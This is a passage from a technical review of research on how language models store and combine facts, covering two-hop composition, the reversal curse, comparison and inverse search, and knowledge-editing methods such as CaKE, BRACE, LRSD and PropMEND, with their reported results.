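| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All 32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned to state every new fact perfectly unless all its layers were held fixed. But it could make little use of a fact as a first hop if the fact was stored only in late layers, or as a second hop if it was stored only in earlier layers. Ordinary fine-tuning stored the facts in both places. This may be why OLMo could use a new fact as a second hop without examples. Small networks trained from scratch, by contrast, stored such facts only in their lower layers. Holding the first 24 layers fixed improved second-hop performance from 1.8 to 0.5 (lower is better).

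### Why facts should come before their consequences

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use stored facts when it reads a consequence of something it already knows. Suppose it has learned where John Doe lives and then reads which language people in his city speak. It can lower its loss by memorizing the new sentence or by learning to get from the stored city to the language. If it reads the consequence first, it has no stored fact to use and can only memorize the sentence.

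To test this, they invented a rule that pretraining could not have taught. They secretly assigned an animal to each of 20 cities, so that a sentence such as "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger", where "dax" and "wug" are invented verbs. They trained OLMo on the facts and consequences for 80 people, showing each sentence eight times, in one of three orders: facts first, consequences first, or shuffled together. Next they trained it on only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and checked whether it could infer the right animals.

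OLMo learned all the training sentences regardless of the order in which they were presented. But it inferred the new people's animals much better when the facts had come first or the sentences had been shuffled. When the consequences had come first, it did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that some other mechanism also contributes a little.

They then checked whether the model had learned a general step from cities to animals. They took the weight changes from training OLMo on the consequences after the facts, and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. If the changes had contained only memorized links from people to animals, the copy would have given the old animals. With weight changes from a model trained on the consequences alone, the average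 rank of the matching animals was 8.4. The old animals also became more probable, with an average rank of 3.3, so the model had memorized some of the links.

The effects depend heavily on the training settings. At about three times the best learning rate, OLMo still learned the facts but was much worse at using them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same general patterns, but more weakly. Picking the right answer from 20 options is easier than producing it from the whole vocabulary. Since every question combined a new fact with a familiar one, the results do not explain how a model could combine two new facts.

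### How much ordinary text teaches

Ordinary web text seems to teach two-hop reasoning slowly, even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and gave them six short statements. Three statements each gave a person's birth year, and the other three each said that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three people. The models had to name the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. This test does not measure how well models combine stored facts. It also does not show a fixed limit for models of this size, since Llama 3 8B could combine facts about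 11 couples in its prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

Such examples take up part of a limited training budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied how to divide that budget between single facts and multi-step examples when some facts appear only on their own. Their models wrote out the intermediate steps, so the results concern chain of thought and not latent composition. On questions about the relationships of 32 invented people, a mixture always worked better than either kind of data alone. For a simplified network, they derive the best weight for single facts in the training loss:

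$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}}$$

Here $z$ is the number of steps in a chain multiplied by the share of facts that appear in multi-step examples. If half of the facts appear in such examples, the best weight on single facts is 50% for two-step chains and about 58% for four-step chains. Longer chains therefore need more weight on single facts, which Huang and colleagues found surprising.

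They also trained a 150-million-parameter model on general mathematical text and worked solutions. With a budget of 10 billion tokens, its loss on school mathematics problems was lowest, at 1.61, when solutions made up 20% of the data. The loss was 1.79 without solutions. With solutions alone it was 7.51, partly because the same solutions were then repeated about 36 times. In shorter runs that kept the total share at 20%, spreading the solutions across all of training gave a loss of 1.74, while saving them all for the last fifth gave 2.41.

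## Reversal, comparison and other limits on using stored knowledge

The failures described so far involve two facts, but a model can also fail to use a single fact that it can recite. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

### One fact in two directions

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and gave each one a unique description. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these facts, the training text always put the name first, and for another 30 it always put the description first. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the models had a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible. Every fact came in 30 wordings. After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions about the facts as follows:

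| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

For the facts that put the name first, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 the correct name was slightly less probable. As with Russ and Hay, the models had not learned even a weak preference for the right answer. Neither more data nor other training settings helped. But GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

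Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered 79% of these questions correctly, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 was right for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Because GPT-4 had named the parent correctly in all 1,573 pairs, the drop for those pairs is from 100% to 33%.

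This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because only OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models, which had no such training, still found the parent much more often than the child.

Later models store far more facts but still have trouble recalling them in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its benchmark. They often failed to recall those facts, especially if the facts were obscure or the question reversed them. When the models were allowed to reason before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise missed.

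### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

When a model trains on "A is B", the update depends on how probable B was after A. It does not reward the model for predicting A from B later, so Berglund and colleagues call it myopic. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave a proof based on a similar idea in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

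Their simplified transformer reads three-token sentences such as "Tom, parent of, John" and "John, child of, Tom". Its knowledge amounts to a table $Y$, with a row for each token it can read and a column for each token it can predict. After reading an entity $x$ and a relation, it gives token $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{Y_{x,y}}}{\sum_{v} e^{Y_{x,v}}}$$

A training sentence that starts with $x$ and ends with $y$ changes each entry in row $x$ by

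$$\Delta Y_{x,v} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p(v \mid x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training on "Tom, parent of, John" therefore raises John's entry in Tom's row and lowers the other entries in that row. It leaves John's row alone. If no training sentence starts with John, his row stays at zero, where it began, and every token in a vocabulary of $M$ tokens has probability $1/M$ after his name. Zhu and colleagues prove that the forward answer approaches certainty while the reversed one never rises above $1/M$. The training data contain other pairs in both directions, but these change other rows and so do not help.

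Suppose the network learns that A leads to B and, separately, that B leads to C. In row A of the same table, training raises the entry for B and lowers all the others, including the entry for C, so the network cannot go directly from A to C. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity and present it as a reason chain of thought is necessary.

This second result comes more from the network's design than from the way it learns. The formula for $p(y \mid x)$ contains the entity but not the relation, so a network that has learned to answer "B" after A will give that answer for every relation, even one for which the correct answer is C. No training method could make it give both answers. The reversal failure comes only from training, which leaves the entry for Tom in John's row empty even though the network could store it.

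Real language models break most of the theorem's assumptions:

- The proof covers one attention layer without an MLP, whereas real models have dozens of layers with both.
- It treats each entity as a single token whose representation has nothing in common with any other. Real names often span several tokens, and related entities have overlapping representations.
- The weights start at zero, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model.
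- Training changes the table directly. In a real network the corresponding scores come from several matrices, and training changes each of them.

Zhu and colleagues relax some of these assumptions for an even simpler network. Its representations only have to be nearly unrelated, and its starting weights can come from pretraining, provided that the relevant answers begin about equally probable. Real models do train with the loss that the theorem assumes, the ordinary one for predicting the next token.

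The reversal curse still occurs when the theorem's other assumptions don't hold. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. When tested on those 60 in the direction it hadn't seen, the network did no better than guessing. The theorem is much less reliable for predicting composition, since networks with only four layers have learned it.

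### Training the missing direction

One solution is to add the missing direction to the training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) divides each text into chunks, reverses the order of the chunks and trains the model on both the original and the reversed version. The words within a chunk keep their order, so names stay intact. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented facts rose from 0% to between 70% and 100%, and pretraining with the method did not harm ordinary prediction.

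Another solution is to hide words. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, then had it predict the full sentence. If the blank covers Daphne Barrington's name, the model has to predict the name after reading about her film. They also tested BERT, an older type of model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, Gemma scored 45.0% and BERT 86.4%. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", Gemma scored 16.7% and BERT 60.2%. When the blanks never covered the first entity, every score fell to 0%.

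The models that succeeded still seemed to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier on the differences between such states. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts, so there was no sign of a general operation for reversing facts, at least not a linear one.

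Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why filling in blanks helps with a sentence in a different order. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. Training on "[blank] is B" teaches such a model to recover A when B comes later, but the reversed question is "B is [blank]", where B comes first. In a one-layer version, the token B at position $j$ adds

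$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{B,A}$$

to the score for A at the blank in position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on the positions of the two tokens, but $Y_{B,A}$ does not, so raising it for one word order also helps with the other. This is the entry that ordinary training leaves at zero in the network of Zhu and colleagues. It is also separate from $Y_{A,B}$, which fits with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the two directions are distinct.

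A third approach needs neither reversed text nor a new training objective. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, borrowed the identity bridge that Lin and colleagues had used for two-hop questions. Suppose a network learns that Alice's husband is Bob. In a table with only these two people, the fact sets one score to 1 and the identity bridges determine $s$:

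| | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "Alice" | $s$ | 1 |
| Row for "Bob" | $x$ | $s$ |

The reversed fact needs $x$, which no training example determines. As in the two-hop case, gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm, which here is

$$\sqrt{1 + 2s^2 + x^2 + 2\,|s^2 - x|}$$

If $s = 0$, the norm is smallest at $x = 0$, and the network learns nothing about Bob's wife. If $s = 1$, the norm is smallest at $x = 1$, where it is 2, compared with 2.24 at $x = 0$. The identity bridges therefore produce the link from Bob back to Alice. This calculation leaves out the relations, but Ma and colleagues' proof includes them and represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

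In a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions about 100 randomly matched couples from almost zero to about 50%. Plain identity bridges, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work, so Ma and colleagues had to write them as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Each of these sentences is a two-hop statement whose second hop is the reversed fact, so the training data contain the missing direction indirectly, although Ma and colleagues regard the sentences as adding no information about who is married to whom. The model sometimes learned to complete the sentences by copying a name, and so answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and about 10% when it was three tokens long.

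### Simple operations on invented biographies

Reversal is one of four operations that Allen-Zhu and Li studied in *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), an earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and a field of study. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about up to half of the people and tested them on the other half.

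Retrieval, the simplest operation, usually worked without chain of thought. When each person had five biographies with the sentences in different orders, the models could state almost any attribute. But some could give a full birth date and still fail to give the year alone, because the month and day had always come first. When the biographies always named a person's employer before the employer's city, the models could give both in that order but did much worse when they had to give the city first.

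Classification asks for a property of a stored fact, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Comparison asks how two people's attributes relate. For some questions, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score, which the models had to infer from the training questions. The table shows accuracy after training on 50,000 people, depending on whether the model wrote down the relevant attribute before it answered:

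| Question | Guessing | Never written | Written in half of training, not in the test | Written in half of training and in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Remainder when dividing the field's score by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Whose field has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
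| Difference between the two scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Chain of thought had to be present in both training and testing to help much. Training the models to write out the attribute barely helped when they later had to answer immediately. When they did write it out, most of the remaining errors came from recalling it wrongly. For instance, with 10,000 people in training, the models recalled the birth month correctly 91.0% of the time. If they answered the even-month question correctly whenever they recalled the right month and guessed on the rest, they would score 95.5%, close to the measured 94.2%.

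The even-month question takes two hops, from the person to October and from October to "even". No training question used a test person's birth month as its first hop, but thousands used October as the bridge. Small networks can learn to answer such questions with enough training, and these models did so for the 12 months of the year. They did much worse with 100 fields of study, although each field appeared in about 500 training questions.

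Comparing two fields is harder still, because the network has to find each person's field and then each field's score. After 2.5 million training examples, the models still did barely better than guessing. They were much more accurate at comparing two birth months, which requires only one lookup per person. Small transformers have also learned to compare ages internally after prolonged training, so a single forward pass can handle this kind of question.

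Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4. It recalled 99% of the birth dates in a set of Wikipedia biographies, but did much worse when it had to answer immediately which of two people was born earlier. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the amount of relevant training data explains the difference. The wider range may also be easier because it includes people born decades apart, and a rough idea of when they lived is enough to order them. GPT-4 is several generations old, and recent frontier models can add some recalled numbers without writing them out.

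Accuracy was close to zero on inverse search, which asks for a person's name given their attributes, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the person's name first appeared. Repeating the full name in every sentence did not help, although the name then often followed an attribute, presumably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence instead of predicting it from the attributes. This is consistent with the experiment in which hiding every word except the first entity left accuracy at 0%.

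Chain of thought does not normally help with inverse search, because the model would have to write down the name it cannot recall. It can help when passages have labels and the model can recall the label from the passage and the passage from the label. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text with the new number. Without such labels, it correctly predicted the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents before training.

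### Reversed, parallel and sequential lookups

These failures place different demands on a network:

| | What the network must retrieve | Does writing out the facts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: "Whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" | One fact, starting from the entity that came last in training | Rarely |
| Comparison: "Who was born earlier, Russ or Hay?" | Two facts that do not depend on each other | Yes |
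| Composition: "Where was Russ's spouse born?" | Two facts, the second of which depends on the first | Yes |

In a reversal, the network has no usable link from the given entity to the answer, so adding layers or writing out steps does not help it retrieve the answer. In a comparison, it has both links and can follow them at the same time. In composition, it has to follow them in order, so success also depends on when and in what form the network represents the bridge entity.

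Reversal and composition share only some remedies. Putting the facts in the prompt works for both. Training on reversed text or blanked-out words adds the missing reverse association, but there is no obvious reason why it should make an existing fact available in higher layers, where it is needed for the second hop. Extra copies of a fact in higher layers would not help with reversal if every copy stored the fact in the same direction.

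*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) had a model draw conclusions from facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This improved accuracy on reversals and on syllogisms, which combine two statements such as "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". The added conclusions already contain the missing links, so this result does not show that the model learned to derive new ones from its weights.

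Some evidence suggests that learning to reverse facts can help a model chain them. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the reversal curse to models representing a concept one way when they read it and another way when they predict it. Balesni and colleagues propose a very similar explanation for two-hop failures. Models designed to keep the two representations consistent could reverse facts and then chain facts stored in their weights to solve large arithmetic problems, on which they outperformed frontier models that had the facts in their prompts. The designs assumed that each concept's position in a sentence is known in advance and that each name refers to exactly one concept, neither of which is true of ordinary text.

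## Training methods meant to make new facts compose

Researchers have tried several ways to teach a model facts that it can use as well as state. Some methods add practice questions or reword the facts, some add a loss on the model's internal states, and one trains a second network to calculate the update to the model. Researchers report large gains on two-hop questions for most of these methods, but a higher score can mean three different things.

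Suppose a researcher teaches a model the false fact that Martin Luther King Jr. was a citizen of Vietnam, and the model then names Hanoi as the capital of his country.

- The answer may have been in the training text. If the model practised this question, it could have memorized a link from King to Hanoi.
- The method may work only for relations it has trained on. The model might give the capital and the language of King's new country but not its highest mountain.
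- The new fact may combine with anything the model already knows about Vietnam.

Only the last of these would solve the problem for someone who needs to keep a model up to date.

### Practice tasks written by another model

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) first sorted the two-hop failures of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B into two kinds: those where the model could still reach the same final answer from a different question with the same bridge entity, and those where no question about that bridge worked. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge at the last token in 60% of Llama's failures of the first kind but only 18% of the second. In the second kind, it appeared around layer 21 of 32 on average. Copying the bridge state from the end of its description to the last token usually worked better for the second kind, while back-patching usually worked better for the first. They conclude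 that the bridge sometimes fails to reach the last token, and sometimes reaches it but is too weak to trigger the second lookup.

The CaKE method has another language model write practice tasks for each new fact. If the new fact makes someone a citizen of Japan, one task says that this person wears green while two other people wear red and blue, and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows the person's country. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the tasks do not give away answers to the test questions. CaKE then adds a small set of weights across all layers of the model and fine-tunes them on these tasks and on plain statements of the fact.

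Neither task makes the model retrieve an old fact about Japan from its weights. In the clothing task, the answer is "Japan", the newly taught word, and in the book task, the prompt supplies the page number. The tasks may therefore leave out the step that matters most for answering two-hop questions about stored facts.

On MQuAKE's altered facts, Yao and colleagues report 57.3% accuracy for CaKE with Llama 3 8B, compared with 27.6% for fine-tuning the same kind of added weights on the facts alone. The difference was smaller with Llama 3 70B, at 65.4% against 53.2% on the altered facts and 94.6% against 90.6% on real changes, such as new heads of government.

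Shi, who proposes the rival method LEGIBLE, tested CaKE using CaKE's own training settings and released data. On the 213 questions where a new fact leads to an old one, CaKE scored 27% to 34% across three models, and plain fine-tuning scored 30% on each. On RippleEdits, CaKE raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76% to 96% when the answer was the newly taught word, although there were only 25 such questions. When the answer was an old fact, CaKE scored 31% and plain fine-tuning scored 30%. Most of CaKE's benefit therefore seems to come from questions whose answers were already in its training text.

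The weak baseline in the original paper may explain more of the difference. CaKE's training data include paraphrases of each fact. Shi's version of plain fine-tuning also uses paraphrases, and it scored 71% on Qwen2.5 across all the two-hop cases, close to CaKE's 75%.

### Practice questions the model writes itself

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that do require old knowledge. The example about King comes from its data. For each new fact, Gemini 3 writes a short news story in which the fact is true. The model that will learn the fact then writes 30 to 60 questions that depend on it, such as which river delta lies in the south of King's country.

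A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. The student starts with the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher, usually without seeing the story. Training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(r \mid c, q)\;\|\;p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

where $c$ is the story, $q$ the question and $r$ the response. The weights $\theta$ belong to the teacher and $\theta'$ to the student. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both give every response the same probability. The student therefore has to produce from its weights what the teacher can work out from its prompt.

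Gao and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B all the facts at once and asked for immediate answers:

| Training on MQuAKE's altered facts | Questions that depend on new facts | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on single-fact questions | 23.7% | 52.7% |
| Imitating the teacher on single-fact questions | 36.0% | 61.2% |
| Imitating the teacher on multi-hop questions | 89.0% | 83.3% |

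The rise from 36.0% to 89.0% shows that the multi-hop questions matter, but it doesn't show that the model combines facts. The practice questions about King include the capital, currency and official language of his country, and MQuAKE asks about the same kinds of facts. The student could have learned a direct link from King to Hanoi while imitating the teacher. Gao and colleagues also tested new wordings, but a model that had learned the direct link could also answer those. A better test would remove every practice question about capitals and then ask the model for capitals.

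They also built a set of more realistic updates, in which invented people become officials and chief executives. Some of its questions require two or three new facts, and the method scored 71.9% on these without written steps. Each practice question pairs one new fact with old ones, so repeating answers from practice is a less obvious explanation for this score. But fine-tuning on single-fact questions already scored 36.5%, so a model may be able to answer some of these questions by naming a newly taught person.

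Chain of thought raised the score for questions with several new facts to 99.0% on the realistic updates, but lowered the overall score on the altered facts from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case the model output the new fact in its reasoning, labeled it fictional and reverted to the old one. Training on the teacher's full reasoning instead of only its answers raised the score with chain of thought to 83.0%.

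Shi tried a smaller version, with about five practice questions per fact and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained models answered 34% to 38% of the 213 test questions correctly, a few points more than with plain fine-tuning. This is not a close replication. Gao and colleagues found that their method still worked with half as many practice questions, but that was still at least 15 per fact. More practice questions might teach the model to use the fact in general, or they might only cover more of what the test asks.

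Later work looks for training that depends less on fixed text. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that training on a passage can tie a new fact to the context in which the model learned it. Alternatively, a student model can write its own answers and a teacher model can correct them. But a student model that does not yet know the fact may write something irrelevant, which leaves the teacher little to correct. Scoring has changed less. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), which presents another self-distillation method, still follows MQuAKE's rule of counting a question as correct if the model answers at least one of its three wordings correctly.

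### Describing the bridge the same way in both facts

In *Anchoring the Bridge across Hops*, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of the training facts. According to Shi, their method, BRACE, adds a description to the bridge entity in both of two invented facts. If the bridge is Toyota, each fact might call it "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". The training sentences rotate through eight descriptions, which the two facts share, and the final answer is never given one. The aim is for the network to represent Toyota the same way whether it is the answer in one fact or the subject of the other. The identity bridge has the same aim but works by repeating the name.

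Shi adapted BRACE to questions that combine one new fact with one old one by adding about six known facts about the bridge, using the same descriptions. Shi removed any real descriptions that revealed the answer, as "the East Asian island nation Taiwan" does for a question about Taiwan's continent. After BRACE training, the model answered 36% to 37% of the 213 questions correctly. The bridge state was no closer to the new entity than after plain fine-tuning.

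The trained models also began to describe every entity before naming it, as in "that sheep-farming archipelago New Zealand". Under the ten-token limit used for the other methods, they often ran out of tokens and scored only 24% to 26%. Shi's results do not settle whether BRACE works when both facts are new, the case it was designed for.

### Pulling a middle layer towards a later one

Dai and colleagues call the difference between stating a fact and reasoning with it the knowing–using gap, and they measured how it changes over time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the facts behind each question. The model learned the facts after about 11 passes through the data. In about a third of the runs, it could also answer the two-hop question by the end, typically about six passes after learning the facts. These successes are weak evidence of composition because,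 as with Shi's single edits, the model had so few new answers to choose from.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the remaining runs fail because training runs out of errors to correct. Once the model states both facts reliably, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change, even if the facts have not reached the layers that would use them. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), adds a loss that does not vanish at that point:

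$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{m} - h_i^{n} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{n} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer and $T$ is the set of tokens in the starting entity's name. Layer $m$ is halfway up the network and layer $n$ is three quarters of the way up. The calculation treats the state at layer $n$ as fixed, so training moves the state at layer $m$ towards it. Unlike the auxiliary losses that Balesni and colleagues tried, this one does not require knowing the bridge entity, and the training data contain no two-hop questions.

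Dai and colleagues tested LRSD on a set of 1,000 new facts taught together:

| Two-hop accuracy | Plain fine-tuning | LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Both facts in each question are new, and there are too many facts for the models to guess the answers easily. LRSD therefore appears to improve composition itself, though the models still fail on more than 80% of the questions.

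It is less clear why LRSD helps. In trials on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%. If LRSD worked only by bringing late information down to the middle of the network, the reversed version should have done worse. The location in the sentence does matter, because applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity's name gave no improvement.

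LRSD did not help when Shi applied it to single edits. Models trained with it correctly answered 11% to 25% of the 213 questions, and each did worse than with plain fine-tuning.

### What these methods do to other facts

Shi also measured how many facts each model still answered correctly after an edit. Neighbouring facts share the edited relation, such as the citizenship of other people. The scores in each cell are for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order:

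| | Neighbouring facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42%, 26%, 33% | 83%, 65%, 75% |
| CaKE | 39%, 25%, 31% | 82%, 71%, 75% |
| Self-distillation | 43%, 33%, 37% | 79%, 73%, 73% |
| BRACE | 48%, 37%, 39% | 81%, 70%, 79% |
| LRSD | 16%, 3%, 14% | 55%, 7%, 47% |

With all of these methods, models lose more than half of the neighbouring facts, which broad benchmarks can miss. Yao and colleagues found that CaKE lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 63.8% to 63.0%, but a model can keep its MMLU score while giving the wrong citizenship for many people.

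LRSD did the most damage, leaving Llama 3 with only 7% of its unrelated facts. Dai and colleagues found that their models still recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time, but did not measure the effect on unrelated ones. The LRSD loss has no term that penalizes changes to other entities. Shi also trained for 40 passes over a single edit, which may have done more damage than training on many facts at once would.

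### A second network that calculates the update

The methods described so far start over with each new fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) instead trains a network in advance to make updates that spread to related questions. It extends MEND, an editing method that uses a second network to calculate weight changes.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction that would make a sentence more probable. PropMEND passes that gradient through the second network, called a hypernetwork, before applying it:

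$$\tilde{W} = W + H_{\phi}\big(\nabla_W\,[-\log p_W(f)]\big)$$

Here $f$ is the sentence that states the new fact, $W$ and $\tilde{W}$ are the model's weights before and after the update, and $H_{\phi}$ is the hypernetwork. To train $H_{\phi}$, Liu and colleagues take thousands of example facts, each with $P$ questions $q_i$ and answers $a_i$ that depend on it, and minimize

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

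Another term penalizes changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions. PropMEND uses questions about the new fact's consequences, whereas MEND uses paraphrases of the fact. When Liu and colleagues switched a smaller version of PropMEND back to paraphrases, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. After this preparation, a user needs only the sentence stating the new fact.

On RippleEdits, they separated questions whose answer appears in the sentence stating the new fact from questions whose answer does not. Ordinary training on that sentence raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on the first group but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the second. PropMEND scored 75.7% on the first group and 22.4% on the second. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4% on the second group, where some questions depend on obscure facts that such a small model may not know.

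A second test shows how far the training carries over. Each new fact links an invented person or company to three real entities. One example is Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. The questions ask for something the model already knows about one of the real entities, such as the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. Liu and colleagues varied whether the hypernetwork had trained on the real entity, here the United States, and on the relation, here currency:

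| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before the update | PropMEND | PropMEND, larger version | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 8.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entity | 6.8% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relation | 10.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The invented people and companies are new in every row, so the 64.0% does not come from memorising particular questions. Much of it still depends on training with the same countries and relations. When both the countries and the relations were new, PropMEND still improved results, and by more than the other editing methods in the comparison. A larger version, with about 20 times as many parameters in its hypernetwork and more than seven times as many training examples, nearly perfected the familiar cases but did no better when both were new.

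The damage follows the same pattern. Accuracy on direct questions about the real entities fell from 91.1% to 85.8% when both the entity and the relation were new to the hypernetwork, but rose slightly, from 91.2% to 93.6%, when it had trained on both. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. The hypernetwork in their main experiments has 163 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the model it edits. The larger version has 3.4 billion, more than twice as many as the model. Shi tested LEGIBLE on the same test set but did not run PropMEND, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

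### Removing the written steps gradually

An earlier method gradually removes a model's written steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first train a model to solve problems by writing out the steps. They then delete a few tokens from the beginning of those steps and continue training, repeating this until only the question and the answer remain. As in a curriculum, the task gets harder in stages, because the model has fewer written steps to rely on each time.

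With this training, the smallest GPT-2 model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training failed on numbers longer than four digits. Mistral 7B solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems, also without written steps.

In these results, the model applied procedures it had practised to numbers in the prompt, so this does not show that it can combine newly stored facts. The two-hop experiments by Balesni and colleagues do not rule out that ability either, because they mixed answers with written steps and immediate answers from the start instead of removing the steps gradually.

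*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a successor called Coconut, which replaces the deleted steps with hidden states. The network feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. This lets its lower layers use a result computed in its upper layers, but the network must run more than one forward pass before it answers.

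## How composition changes with model size and generation

The larger GPT-3 models of 2022 had about the same compositionality gap as the smaller ones. In the Llama 3 family the gap narrowed with size, and larger Llama 2 models showed clearer signs of completing the first hop. Leading models have since become much better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the steps. But successive models usually differ in size, training data and training methods, so a better score alone doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

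### Facts joined by numbers

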